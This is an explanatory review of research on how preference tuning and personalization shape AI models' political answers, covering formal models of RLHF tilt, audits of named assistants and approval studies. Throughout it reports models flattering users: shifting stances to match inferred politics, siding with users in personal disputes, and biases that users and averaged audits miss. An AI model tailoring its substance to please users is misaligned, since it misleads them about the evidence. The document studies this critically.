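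Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation. The researchers suggest using a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, but it would be too high for some and too low for others. They didn't test their correction in training, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* sampling by subtracting an agreement score.

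A more basic problem with political questions is that the penalty applies when the user is factually wrong, and opposing a carbon tax isn't a factual error. But the mathematics doesn't require the belief to be false, so a developer could apply the penalty whenever a user reveals a political opinion. This would keep the share of hostile answers given to opponents at 40%. The target would then be the starting model's split, so any bias in that model's text would remain.

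### Keeping minority views

Penalising agreement does nothing to stop a majority view from growing, which happens even when the reward is the same for everyone. Some evidence suggests that real models lose variety in this way. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, asked ten open models to stand in for groups of people. In one task, the models matched words such as "chalk" and "obligation" to colours. In another, they judged whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and made similar comparisons between politicians. Versions tuned on preferences mostly showed no more variety than their untuned counterparts. None of the models varied as much as people did on the colour task, so tuning can't be the only cause.

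Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It can be split into two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = cross-entropy(π, π_base) − entropy(π)

Cross-entropy is high when the assistant gives answers that were unlikely under the starting model, and entropy is high when its answers vary widely. Ordinary RLHF gives both terms the same weight, 1/β, so a developer who weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model also weakens the incentive for variety.

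Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight:

average reward + a × entropy(π) − b × cross-entropy(π, π_base)

The optimal assistant gives an answer with probability proportional to π_base^(b/a) × p^(1/a), where *p* is again the share of raters who prefer that answer. When *a* = 1, the exponent on *p* is 1, so the raters' preferences count once.

When *a* and *b* are both 0.1, which is ordinary RLHF at β = 10, a model trained on the raters who split 60/40 on the carbon tax gives the majority view in 99% of its answers. Raising *a* to 1 and keeping *b* at 0.1 lowers that share to 61%.

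This method mainly reflects the raters, although it looks like a mirror design. The starting model's split enters the formula raised to the power of 0.1, which flattens it almost completely. If the sources favoured the tax 90 to 10 and the raters still split 60/40, the assistant would favour it only 65% of the time. The method also doesn't remove sycophancy. With a one-point premium for agreement, opponents of the tax would still get a hostile answer 72% of the time. That is far better than nearly 100% under ordinary RLHF at β = 10, but the sources are only 40% hostile.

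Proportional answers may also be undesirable when raters disagree by accident. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, where raters disagree in 37% of cases, and much of that is probably noise. An assistant that reproduced this disagreement would give a worse answer more than a third of the time. They got the best results with values of *a* between those of ordinary training and full proportionality.

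The usual way to get more varied answers from a model is to raise the temperature, which makes its choice of each word more random. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Soft Preference Learning gave a better combination of variety and quality than raising the temperature did, on all nine pairs of measures. Its answers remained readable, while high temperatures soon produced gibberish.

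Greater variety made first answers less accurate, which matters because most people ask an assistant only once. On easy school mathematics problems, the standard model was right on the first attempt 34% of the time, and a slightly more varied one 24%. With 128 attempts at the hardest problems, however, the more varied model solved 58% and the standard one 49%.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) explain the loss of variety differently. They argue that maximising average reward itself causes it, because a model gets more practice at answers it already gives often. If two answers are equally good and better than the rest, but the model starts out giving one slightly more often, that answer is reinforced more, becomes still more common and eventually displaces the other.

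Their proof concerns training on average reward alone. With a KL penalty, the optimal assistant gives two equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so the penalty helps if training gets close to the optimum. The two explanations can both be right, since one describes the optimum and the other describes how training approaches it. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the model gives that answer, so that the model learns to give answers in proportion to their rewards. This worked well on artificial grids and in designing molecules. However, if two answers about the carbon tax earned equal rewards, the model would give each half the time, whatever the sources contained.

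### Several views in one answer

All these calculations assume that each answer takes one side, but answers from tuned assistants often don't. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* drew five answers from each model to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The Llama 2 base model mostly gave one-sided answers, and sometimes contradicted itself from one attempt to the next. The tuned version mostly covered both sides, and did so consistently. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words against the base model's 37.

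Base models also wrote answers very like the tuned models' when shown a few well-chosen examples, which suggests that tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. The models date from 2023 and GPT-4 did the labelling, so the exact results are weak evidence about current assistants, though the shift itself is easy to recognise in them.

The tilt formula can also explain this shift. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting model gives a balanced answer 5% of the time and raters prefer it enough to give it a two-point lead over either one-sided answer. Balanced answers then rise to 28% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 3. The formula that nearly eliminated a 40% view can also make a rare but fair answer the standard one, depending on what raters reward.

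Training a model for variety between answers can make an individual answer one-sided, as sample replies published by Slocum and colleagues show. Given the statement that class divides people more than nationality does, the ordinary model discusses both kinds of division. The model trained for variety argues only that class matters more, citing the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon.

Even so, a rater who hasn't read the 100 sources has no way to tell whether a balanced answer has the proportions right.

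### Whether RLHF maximises average satisfaction

A developer might accept some distortion of the sources to make an assistant that pleases as many people as possible. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) question whether RLHF achieves even that. RLHF fits one set of rewards to comparisons by people who want different things, so it trains the assistant for what the paper calls a "mythical user".

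They assume that each person gets some utility, between 0 and 1, from each possible answer. Distortion compares the best average utility that any assistant could achieve with the average that a training method achieves:

distortion = best possible average utility / average utility achieved

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users get half the benefit they could have had. The analysis uses the worst case over all possible populations.

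Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons show what people prefer but give only weak evidence of how much they care. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from B. If people choose fairly consistently, the first group picks A about 99% of the time, while the second picks B only about 62% of the time because its preference is weak. Each answer then wins almost exactly half of the comparisons. Average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B, but the comparisons would look the same if the labels were swapped, so no training method that uses only one comparison per person can determine which answer to give.

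How bad this gets depends on how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. Call this sharpness *s*. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it describes the users and has nothing to do with tilt strength.) If everyone provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At *s* = 5, the value in the example, this minimum is about 2.5. A method called Nash learning achieves the minimum. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for the mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF's worst case grows at least in proportion to *s* without a KL limit, about twice as fast as the minimum, and can grow exponentially with one.

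The exponential case needs three possible answers, A, B and C. Most users love C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B and gets nothing from A or C. Nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve C, so the reward model has little direct evidence of how A compares with B. It ranks B above A because the minority's enthusiasm gives B slightly more wins against C. If the starting model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps the assistant from using it, so the assistant has to choose between A and B. It picks B, which only the minority wants.

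Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits its scores the same way reward models are fitted, so its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The ranking could also depend on which models the site pairs most often.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponential case arises because the compared answers differ from those the starting model would write. Gölz and colleagues had left open what happens without this mismatch. Oko and colleagues studied a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. If the compared answers are drawn from the starting model itself, this version's worst-case distortion is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. Otherwise, in a typical range of settings, distortion grows roughly in proportion to *s* × *B*, where *B* is a limit on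 the mismatch, measured as a logarithm. If the data contained some answers up to 20 times as often as the starting model would write them, *B* would be about 3.

This reply is strong because it turns an alarming result about RLHF into practical advice about data. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But developers don't always avoid a mismatch. Slocum and colleagues, for example, tuned a Mistral model on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its own research.

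Neither side of this dispute defends a design that reflects its sources neutrally. With only two answers and raters who split 60/40, Nash learning would give the majority's answer every time, or as often as the KL limit allowed. That may be the best available guess about what pleases people on average, but it hides the minority view even more than RLHF does at a moderate tilt strength.

Satisfaction can rise further if different people get different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom likes only one of two answers. Any assistant that treats both types alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while one that can distinguish them achieves 1. Their training method uses information about users, such as saved memories and custom instructions. It guarantees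 a good result for every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap.

The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both results illustrate that real losses can be far smaller than the theoretical worst cases.

Serving people the coffee they like does no harm. But if the two answers were for and against a carbon tax, the same method would give supporters the answer in favour and opponents the answer against, and it would get a perfect score, an average utility of 1.

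## Answers that change with the user's politics

An assistant can only give supporters and opponents of a carbon tax different answers if it can tell them apart. It can often do this from the views users mention, the politically loaded words they choose and what they said in earlier conversations. Its answer can then change even though the sources stay the same.

### How an assistant learns who is asking

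Some users tell the model their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the askers didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77% of the questions. This fell to 14 to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85 to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

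On the researchers' main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive. This need not be favouritism, because models that start out on the left have little room to move further left. They may also have made assumptions about the anonymous asker. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A model's account of its own guesses is weak evidence, but people who don't mention their politics may still get an answer tailored to what the model assumes about them.

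Vocabulary can also reveal a user's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term made seven open models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and three closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%. Some switching may be reasonable, since the terms aren't exact synonyms and "illegal" already contains part of an argument.

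The same team also gave models short biographies of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Assistants can also carry information from one conversation to the next. Custom instructions are text that a user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. Saved memories are notes that the assistant makes about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by between 0.3 percentage points, for Claude 4.6 Opus, and 21.4, for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect.

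A model can agree with users more without tailoring its answers to their politics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles produced the largest increases in agreement, but models reflected a person's viewpoint more closely only when they could infer it accurately. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 58% of the affected questions drew sycophantic answers with at least three quarters of the user profiles. On those questions, having a profile seems to have mattered more than what was in it.

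### Measuring the shift

To isolate political tailoring, a researcher can ask one question under several opposing identities and keep everything else the same. Suppose five users ask about the carbon tax. Their identities run from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favour), and a judge scores each answer from 0 (against the tax) to 10 (for it). The researcher then fits a straight line:

stance = a + b × identity

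Here *b* is how many points the answer moves towards the user's side for each step of identity. If the five users get answers of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, *b* is 1. If they all get a 5, *b* is 0, as a mirror design requires. A negative *b* means the assistant argues against its users. The average stance is 5 in both examples, so only *b* distinguishes them.

### The September 2026 audit

Timoneda (2026) ran this kind of test in 7,500 conversations for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. The audit covered GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three open models: Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

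Scripted users revealed their views over several messages without naming a party. They then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. One group of users revealed nothing before asking. Each combination of system, topic and identity had 50 conversations. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, including their own, but the main results held with either judge alone.

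Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the system gives no view of its own, even if it sets out both sides at length. A perfect mirror design would therefore "refuse" every question about abortion, so a high refusal rate is not a fault in such a design. Refusing becomes a problem when the system gives some users a position and not others.

The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

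| System | Refusals, all users | Took a position with strong conservatives | Took a position with strong liberals | Shift per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none |

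GPT-5.5 usually took a position. Its answers averaged 4.8 for strong conservatives, which is a compromise, and 8.4 for strong liberals, which means legal in nearly all cases. DeepSeek took a position much less often, but when it did, its average ranged from 0.1 for strong conservatives to 8.2 for strong liberals. Grok's average ranged from 0.1 to 4.1, so even strong liberals got a slightly restrictive answer. Mistral's averages were on the liberal side for every group, between 6.7 and 8.4.

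Claude's shift of 0.30 is based on only 65 answers, 48 of them to strong conservatives, so the true shift could easily be zero. There is firmer evidence that Claude took a position more often with strong conservatives (35% of its answers) than with everyone else (about 3%).

A system that refused the direct question could still treat users differently earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the replies that came before the question, as users described their views. DeepSeek's reply to the user's closing statement averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals. For many of these users, DeepSeek's replies had already shown which side it favoured before it declined to take one.

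### Neutral on average, different for each user

Catalan independence is the clearest example of how an audit can miss unequal treatment. GPT-5.5 refused almost nobody. On a scale from 0 (firmly against independence) to 10 (firmly for it), its answers averaged 2.80, 3.09, 5.65, 6.40 and 6.95 for the five kinds of user, from strong unionists to strong supporters of independence. The mean of those five numbers is 4.98, almost exactly the middle of the scale. A developer who checked only refusals and the average stance would see a helpful, neutral assistant and miss the gap of more than four points between its answers to the two extremes.

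Timoneda argues that developers' rules tend to miss differences between the answers given to users with different politics. A company will notice frequent refusals, and a journalist can quote a partisan answer, but finding these differences requires comparing conversations. Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 hides them further, reducing DeepSeek's measured shift on abortion from 1.53 points per step to 0.36.

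An auditor of a mirror design should score the balance of views each user is told about, as well as the stance of each answer. Two answers can both decline to take a side yet give the sides very different amounts of space, and a stance score can miss that difference.

### Pizza, climate change and two versions of Grok

The pizza question tested how the systems answer when nothing is at stake, and all six moved towards the user's taste. GPT-5.5's answers to a user who hated pineapple on pizza and one who loved it differed by about 5 points out of 10. Grok's differed by almost 9, and Gemma's by about 7.6, though Gemma never took a side on abortion. Gemma can evidently follow its users, so something in its training or setup prevents it from doing so on abortion. Timoneda calls this restraint a policy, but we can't tell from its behaviour alone how much of it Google intended.

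On settled questions, most systems' answers changed little with the user's politics. All six condemned Nazism, even to users who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and firm believers almost the same answer. Gemma took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok took the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them, although it scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users had not revealed their views.

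Between releases, Grok also stopped matching its abortion answers to the politics of liberal users, but it still matched them to those of conservatives. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives, compared with 4.4 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3. With strong conservatives, Grok 4.3 took a position in 16% of its answers, up from 1% for Grok 3, and those answers averaged 0.8.

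With refusals counted as 5, Grok's overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have shown little of the change. The comparison is weakened by its reliance on a single model for scoring and on February conversations that were not part of the registered study. It also can't show whether Grok's developer, xAI, intended the change. But if one update can cause such a change, the abortion table, which describes mid-2026, may not match the versions people use now.

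### ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions

Timoneda's users revealed their politics within a single conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, November 2025), a much smaller study, tested the effect of information that ChatGPT keeps between conversations. It used three accounts, one model (GPT-4o) and eight questions. One persona had typical Republican views and another typical Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT got these views from either custom instructions or conversations saved to memory, while a neutral version had neither.

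When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing physical border barriers "where needed" and setting term limits for Congress. The Democratic persona's list included automatic voter registration and clean energy, and was much closer to the neutral list. Neither persona had mentioned immigration, so ChatGPT seems to have inferred other Republican opinions from the four it was given.

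Some differences were subtler. All the answers supported requiring voter registration in America, but the Democratic persona's answers discussed problems with the current system and the Republican persona's didn't. Answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

These are examples rather than measurements. The researchers asked most questions only once per version, so chance could explain many of the differences. On average, the two Democratic versions shared 30% of their distinct words, and the two Republican versions shared 23%. Republican and Democratic versions shared 24 or 25%, so by that measure the two Republican versions were no more alike than versions for opposing parties. The border barriers example is harder to explain by chance.

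The study also shows how hard it is for users to know what an assistant has stored. Memory was on by default. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the persona's views ten times, but it saved a view on abortion after a longer discussion, and then two more views from a single sentence each. Even after 20 messages of argument, it didn't save the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes until the researchers explicitly told it to remember.

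### Harmless adaptation and changes of substance

An assistant can adapt an answer about the carbon tax to different users' needs in many ways without changing its account of the debate, but each kind of adaptation can go too far.

| What changes | Harmless adaptation | Change of substance |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Answering in Spanish when the question is in Spanish | Calling it a "job-killing tax" because the user does |
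| Level | Explaining the tax to a 14-year-old without jargon | Telling the 14-year-old that everyone agrees, because the dispute is complicated |
| Tone | Acknowledging that higher heating bills are a real worry | Calling the tax a mistake because the user is worried |
| Relevance | Telling a lorry driver what would happen to diesel prices | Leaving out a refund that would cover part of the driver's costs |

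The tone and substance of an answer don't always change together. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models with randomly generated user profiles. The profiles increased the models' emotional alignment with users, but their effect on independent judgement depended on the role the model was playing.

Tailoring for relevance is the hardest kind to keep harmless, because choosing what matters to a lorry driver means leaving other things out. Adding relevant details to a common account is safer than replacing parts of it. An opponent and a supporter of the tax could then get different examples but still learn the same main arguments and the same 60 to 40 split among the sources.

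### Respecting the user's values

There is a good case for adapting an answer to the user's values when the question depends on values. A financial adviser asks about a client's goals before recommending anything. An assistant that ignored what its users cared about would have to use somebody else's priorities, probably the developer's. If a user's custom instructions say that they put their family's budget first, they have asked for advice on that basis, and it would be odd for the assistant to ignore this when judging a carbon tax for them.

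The user can't see what the assistant left out. An opponent of the tax who never hears about the refunds can't object to the omission or know that a supporter was told about them. The answer may give no hint that a profile affected it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, an automated judge could trace the bias to the user's profile in only 2% of cases for GPT-5.4 mini and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

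An assistant may also be guessing at values the user doesn't hold. Timoneda's abortion script ended with a question about guns, which the users had never mentioned. When Grok took a position, it gave a bare "Yes" to free access to guns in 35% of its answers to strong opponents of abortion, and never to supporters of abortion rights. But many people oppose abortion and also want strict gun laws. The script had just asked Grok to place the user on a political scale, which may have encouraged the guess. Even a correct guess doesn't justify endorsing everything the user believes. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, counts agreeing with exaggerated value claims as a failure, as it does agreeing with false factual claims.

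Karadal and Keküllüoğlu propose that assistants stop personalising answers when people ask for information. That is a sensible rule for questions about what happened or who believes what, but it is too strict for advice. An assistant could give everyone the same account of the carbon tax and then apply the priorities that a user has actually stated:

> You've said your family's budget comes first. On that basis, the tax looks worse if the refunds arrive months after the higher bills, and better if they arrive before them. Someone who cared most about cutting emissions might support it either way.

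## How much approval a balanced answer costs

An assistant designed to mirror its sources gives everyone the same account of the carbon tax, but users may prefer one that takes their side. If so, a developer has to give up some approval to keep the account balanced. On most of the political issues researchers have tested, the loss is small.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed maximum equal approval in February 2025 as a way to choose a neutral answer. Researchers would ask people on each side of a debate whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, then choose the answer with the highest equal approval across all sides. Stray rejected the simpler idea that a neutral AI should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would have to omit any argument good enough to persuade someone.

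Stray and colleagues later gave the idea a formal definition, based on approval in general. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, let s₁(x,y) and s₂(x,y) be the two sides' average approval, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

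y* = the answer in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x,y) − s₂(x,y)|

Suppose a developer tests five answers about the carbon tax and gets these invented scores:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the case for the tax | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Only the case against it | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both cases, plus the fact that 85% of economists favour the tax | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Both cases, without the economists | 0.69 | 0.68 |
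| A refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier, because both sides prefer either of the answers that give both cases. The other four answers are on the frontier. Of these, the one that gives both cases without the economists has the smallest gap, so it is the maximum equal approval answer. A developer could also compare answers by the ratio of their two scores, or look for the answer whose lower score is highest. If answers can vary smoothly, all three methods lead to the same point.

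Maximum equal approval differs from maximum average approval because it doesn't depend on the size of each side. If 80% of users supported the tax, the answer that mentions the economists would have the highest average approval, at 0.70, but the answer that leaves them out would still have the highest equal approval.

### The PARETO study

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues built a dataset called PARETO, which covers 20 US policy issues that depend on values, including abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. For each issue they adapted ten questions, almost all from Reddit posts. Some of the questions were neutral and some were heavily slanted. They then generated eight answers of about 150 words to each question.

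Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.4 each wrote a default answer. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and reached no verdict.

The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated how much they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". In the table, the conservative side means people who took the more conservative position on the issue, regardless of how they described their own politics.

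| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case only (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Balanced answers scored 0.06 (about 8%) lower with each side than answers that agreed with that side. Answers that took the opposing side scored 0.27 lower. The balanced answer was the maximum equal approval answer on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer was on more than 15%.

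Balance reduced approval much more on some issues. It lowered conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attributed these losses to people objecting to the answer including the other side at all. One participant, asked about school vouchers, complained that there were "not two sides of this coin". People who strongly disliked a balanced answer were somewhat more likely to complain about false balance, but participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones.

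Participants rated one-sided answers that agreed with them as at least as fair as balanced ones. Fairness ratings fell by no more than 2% on average when an answer presented both sides instead of only the participant's. People don't seem to penalise an answer for leaving out their opponents' views, so a developer can't use these ratings to check whether an answer is balanced.

The default answers of every model except Grok were more popular with liberals, and GPT had the widest gap. Grok looked neutral on average, but it pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. Its default answers were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of the issues, so some other answer nearly always did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

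Balanced answers scored 0.08 higher in approval than GPT's default answers among conservatives and only 0.03 lower among liberals. With equal numbers on each side, switching to balanced answers would have raised GPT's average approval. Balanced answers lose approval overall only if the alternative is to tell each user what they already think.

### Guessing which side a user is on

An assistant that takes sides will sometimes guess wrong, and a wrong guess is expensive. Averaged over the two sides in PARETO, an agreeing answer scored 0.745, a balanced one 0.685 and an opposing one 0.475. If the assistant guesses correctly with probability *q*, taking the user's side beats balance only when:

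0.745q + 0.475(1 − q) > 0.685

This requires *q* to be above about 0.78. An assistant that guesses less accurately would get more approval by giving everyone the balanced answer, even if its developer cared only about popularity. The same threshold applies to an assistant that knows nothing about its users. If more than about 78% of them favoured a policy, always arguing for it would get more approval on average than the balanced answer.

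Guessing a user's view on one issue from their opinions on others is risky. Most PARETO participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed the usual left-right divide only loosely. But many users state their view or ask a slanted question, so the AI doesn't need to guess. Better AI memory also makes correct guesses easier, so the approval a developer gives up by staying balanced may grow.

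PARETO may also underestimate how popular agreement can be, because its one-sided answers stated their arguments as facts. An answer that mostly agrees but concedes a point, like the earlier reply to the carbon tax opponent, might score higher than either kind PARETO tested.

Balanced answers lose little approval, so a developer can accept the loss, but ordinary preference tuning could still eliminate most of them because a high tilt strength magnifies small preferences. Suppose people chose the agreeing answer over the balanced one in 55% of direct comparisons. (This number is invented, because PARETO didn't include such comparisons.) At a tilt strength of 10, a model that initially gave both kinds equally often would give the agreeing kind 88% of the time.

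### Perceived slant

In an earlier study, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans which way models' answers leaned, not whether they approved of them. The participants made 180,126 judgements, comparing answers from 24 models on 30 political questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

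A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and increased users' satisfaction. This fits the PARETO result that balanced answers gained more approval from conservatives than they lost from liberals. The two studies used different models and questions, so their agreement on the direction of the lean is fairly good evidence that readers did perceive it.

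Perceived slant is a poor measure of how accurately an answer reflects its sources. If 85% of economists favour a carbon tax, an accurate report of their views may seem slanted to the tax's opponents. A refusal may show no slant and still please nobody, which is why Stray and colleagues measure approval instead.

### Agreement in personal conflicts

People may react differently when a question concerns their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

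The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute, such as one over household duties, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But agreement also made them more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreeing ones.

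These results don't necessarily contradict PARETO, because the experiments compared different things. Cheng and colleagues had no balanced condition. They instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. A preference for the other chatbot is unsurprising and doesn't show that people would prefer flattery to a fair account of both sides.

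The closest comparison in PARETO is between answers for and against the participant's side. Answers for it scored 0.27 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In the live chats about real conflicts, agreement raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 0.08 of the scale's length. The largest effect in the imagined disputes was 0.90 points, or 0.15. So the preference for agreement over opposition was larger in PARETO, although the studies asked different questions, and someone can think a reply is of high quality without approving of it.

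The subject still matters, because a verdict on a quarrel criticises the user rather than a policy such as a carbon tax. An assistant can also check sources on a political question, but in a quarrel the user usually supplies all the evidence and the other person isn't there to respond. In the experiments, replies that agreed with the user were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

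PARETO participants also read a short answer to a question that somebody else had supposedly asked, while people in the live chats described something that had happened to them and could argue with the reply. Neither study shows how much approval a balanced answer would lose in a conversation about the user's own life. The loss might be very small, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. But a reply that users took as approval might also do little to make them reconsider.

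Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently called their chatbot objective or fair, about equally often whether it agreed with them or criticised them. Together with the fairness ratings in PARETO, this suggests that people have trouble noticing when an assistant is biased in their favour.

### Whether users discount agreement

People who know that an assistant tends to agree with them could discount its agreement, as they might discount praise from a salesperson. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for signs of this in an experiment with 1,510 Americans. Each participant completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes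 before deciding.

On average, 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank from about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot to 0.81 with it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Another version of the chatbot was told to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Its arguments supported that leaning 77% of the time, and the gap stayed almost as wide as it was without a chatbot. So agreement did affect decisions, but at ordinary levels the useful information in the conversations outweighed its effect.

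Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect some agreement and correct for it. Suppose good advice would be to invest $50, but an assistant adds $10 for anyone who leans towards investing. A user who knows this hears $60, subtracts $10 and invests the right amount. If a new version adds $20, the same user still subtracts only $10 and invests too much.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount agreement. But frequent users may differ in other ways, and nobody measured how much people discounted agreement. The ordinary chatbot also raised many opposing arguments, which could have influenced people who took everything it said at face value.

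Discounting can correct an exaggerated figure, but it can't restore an argument that the answer left out, such as the carbon tax refunds.

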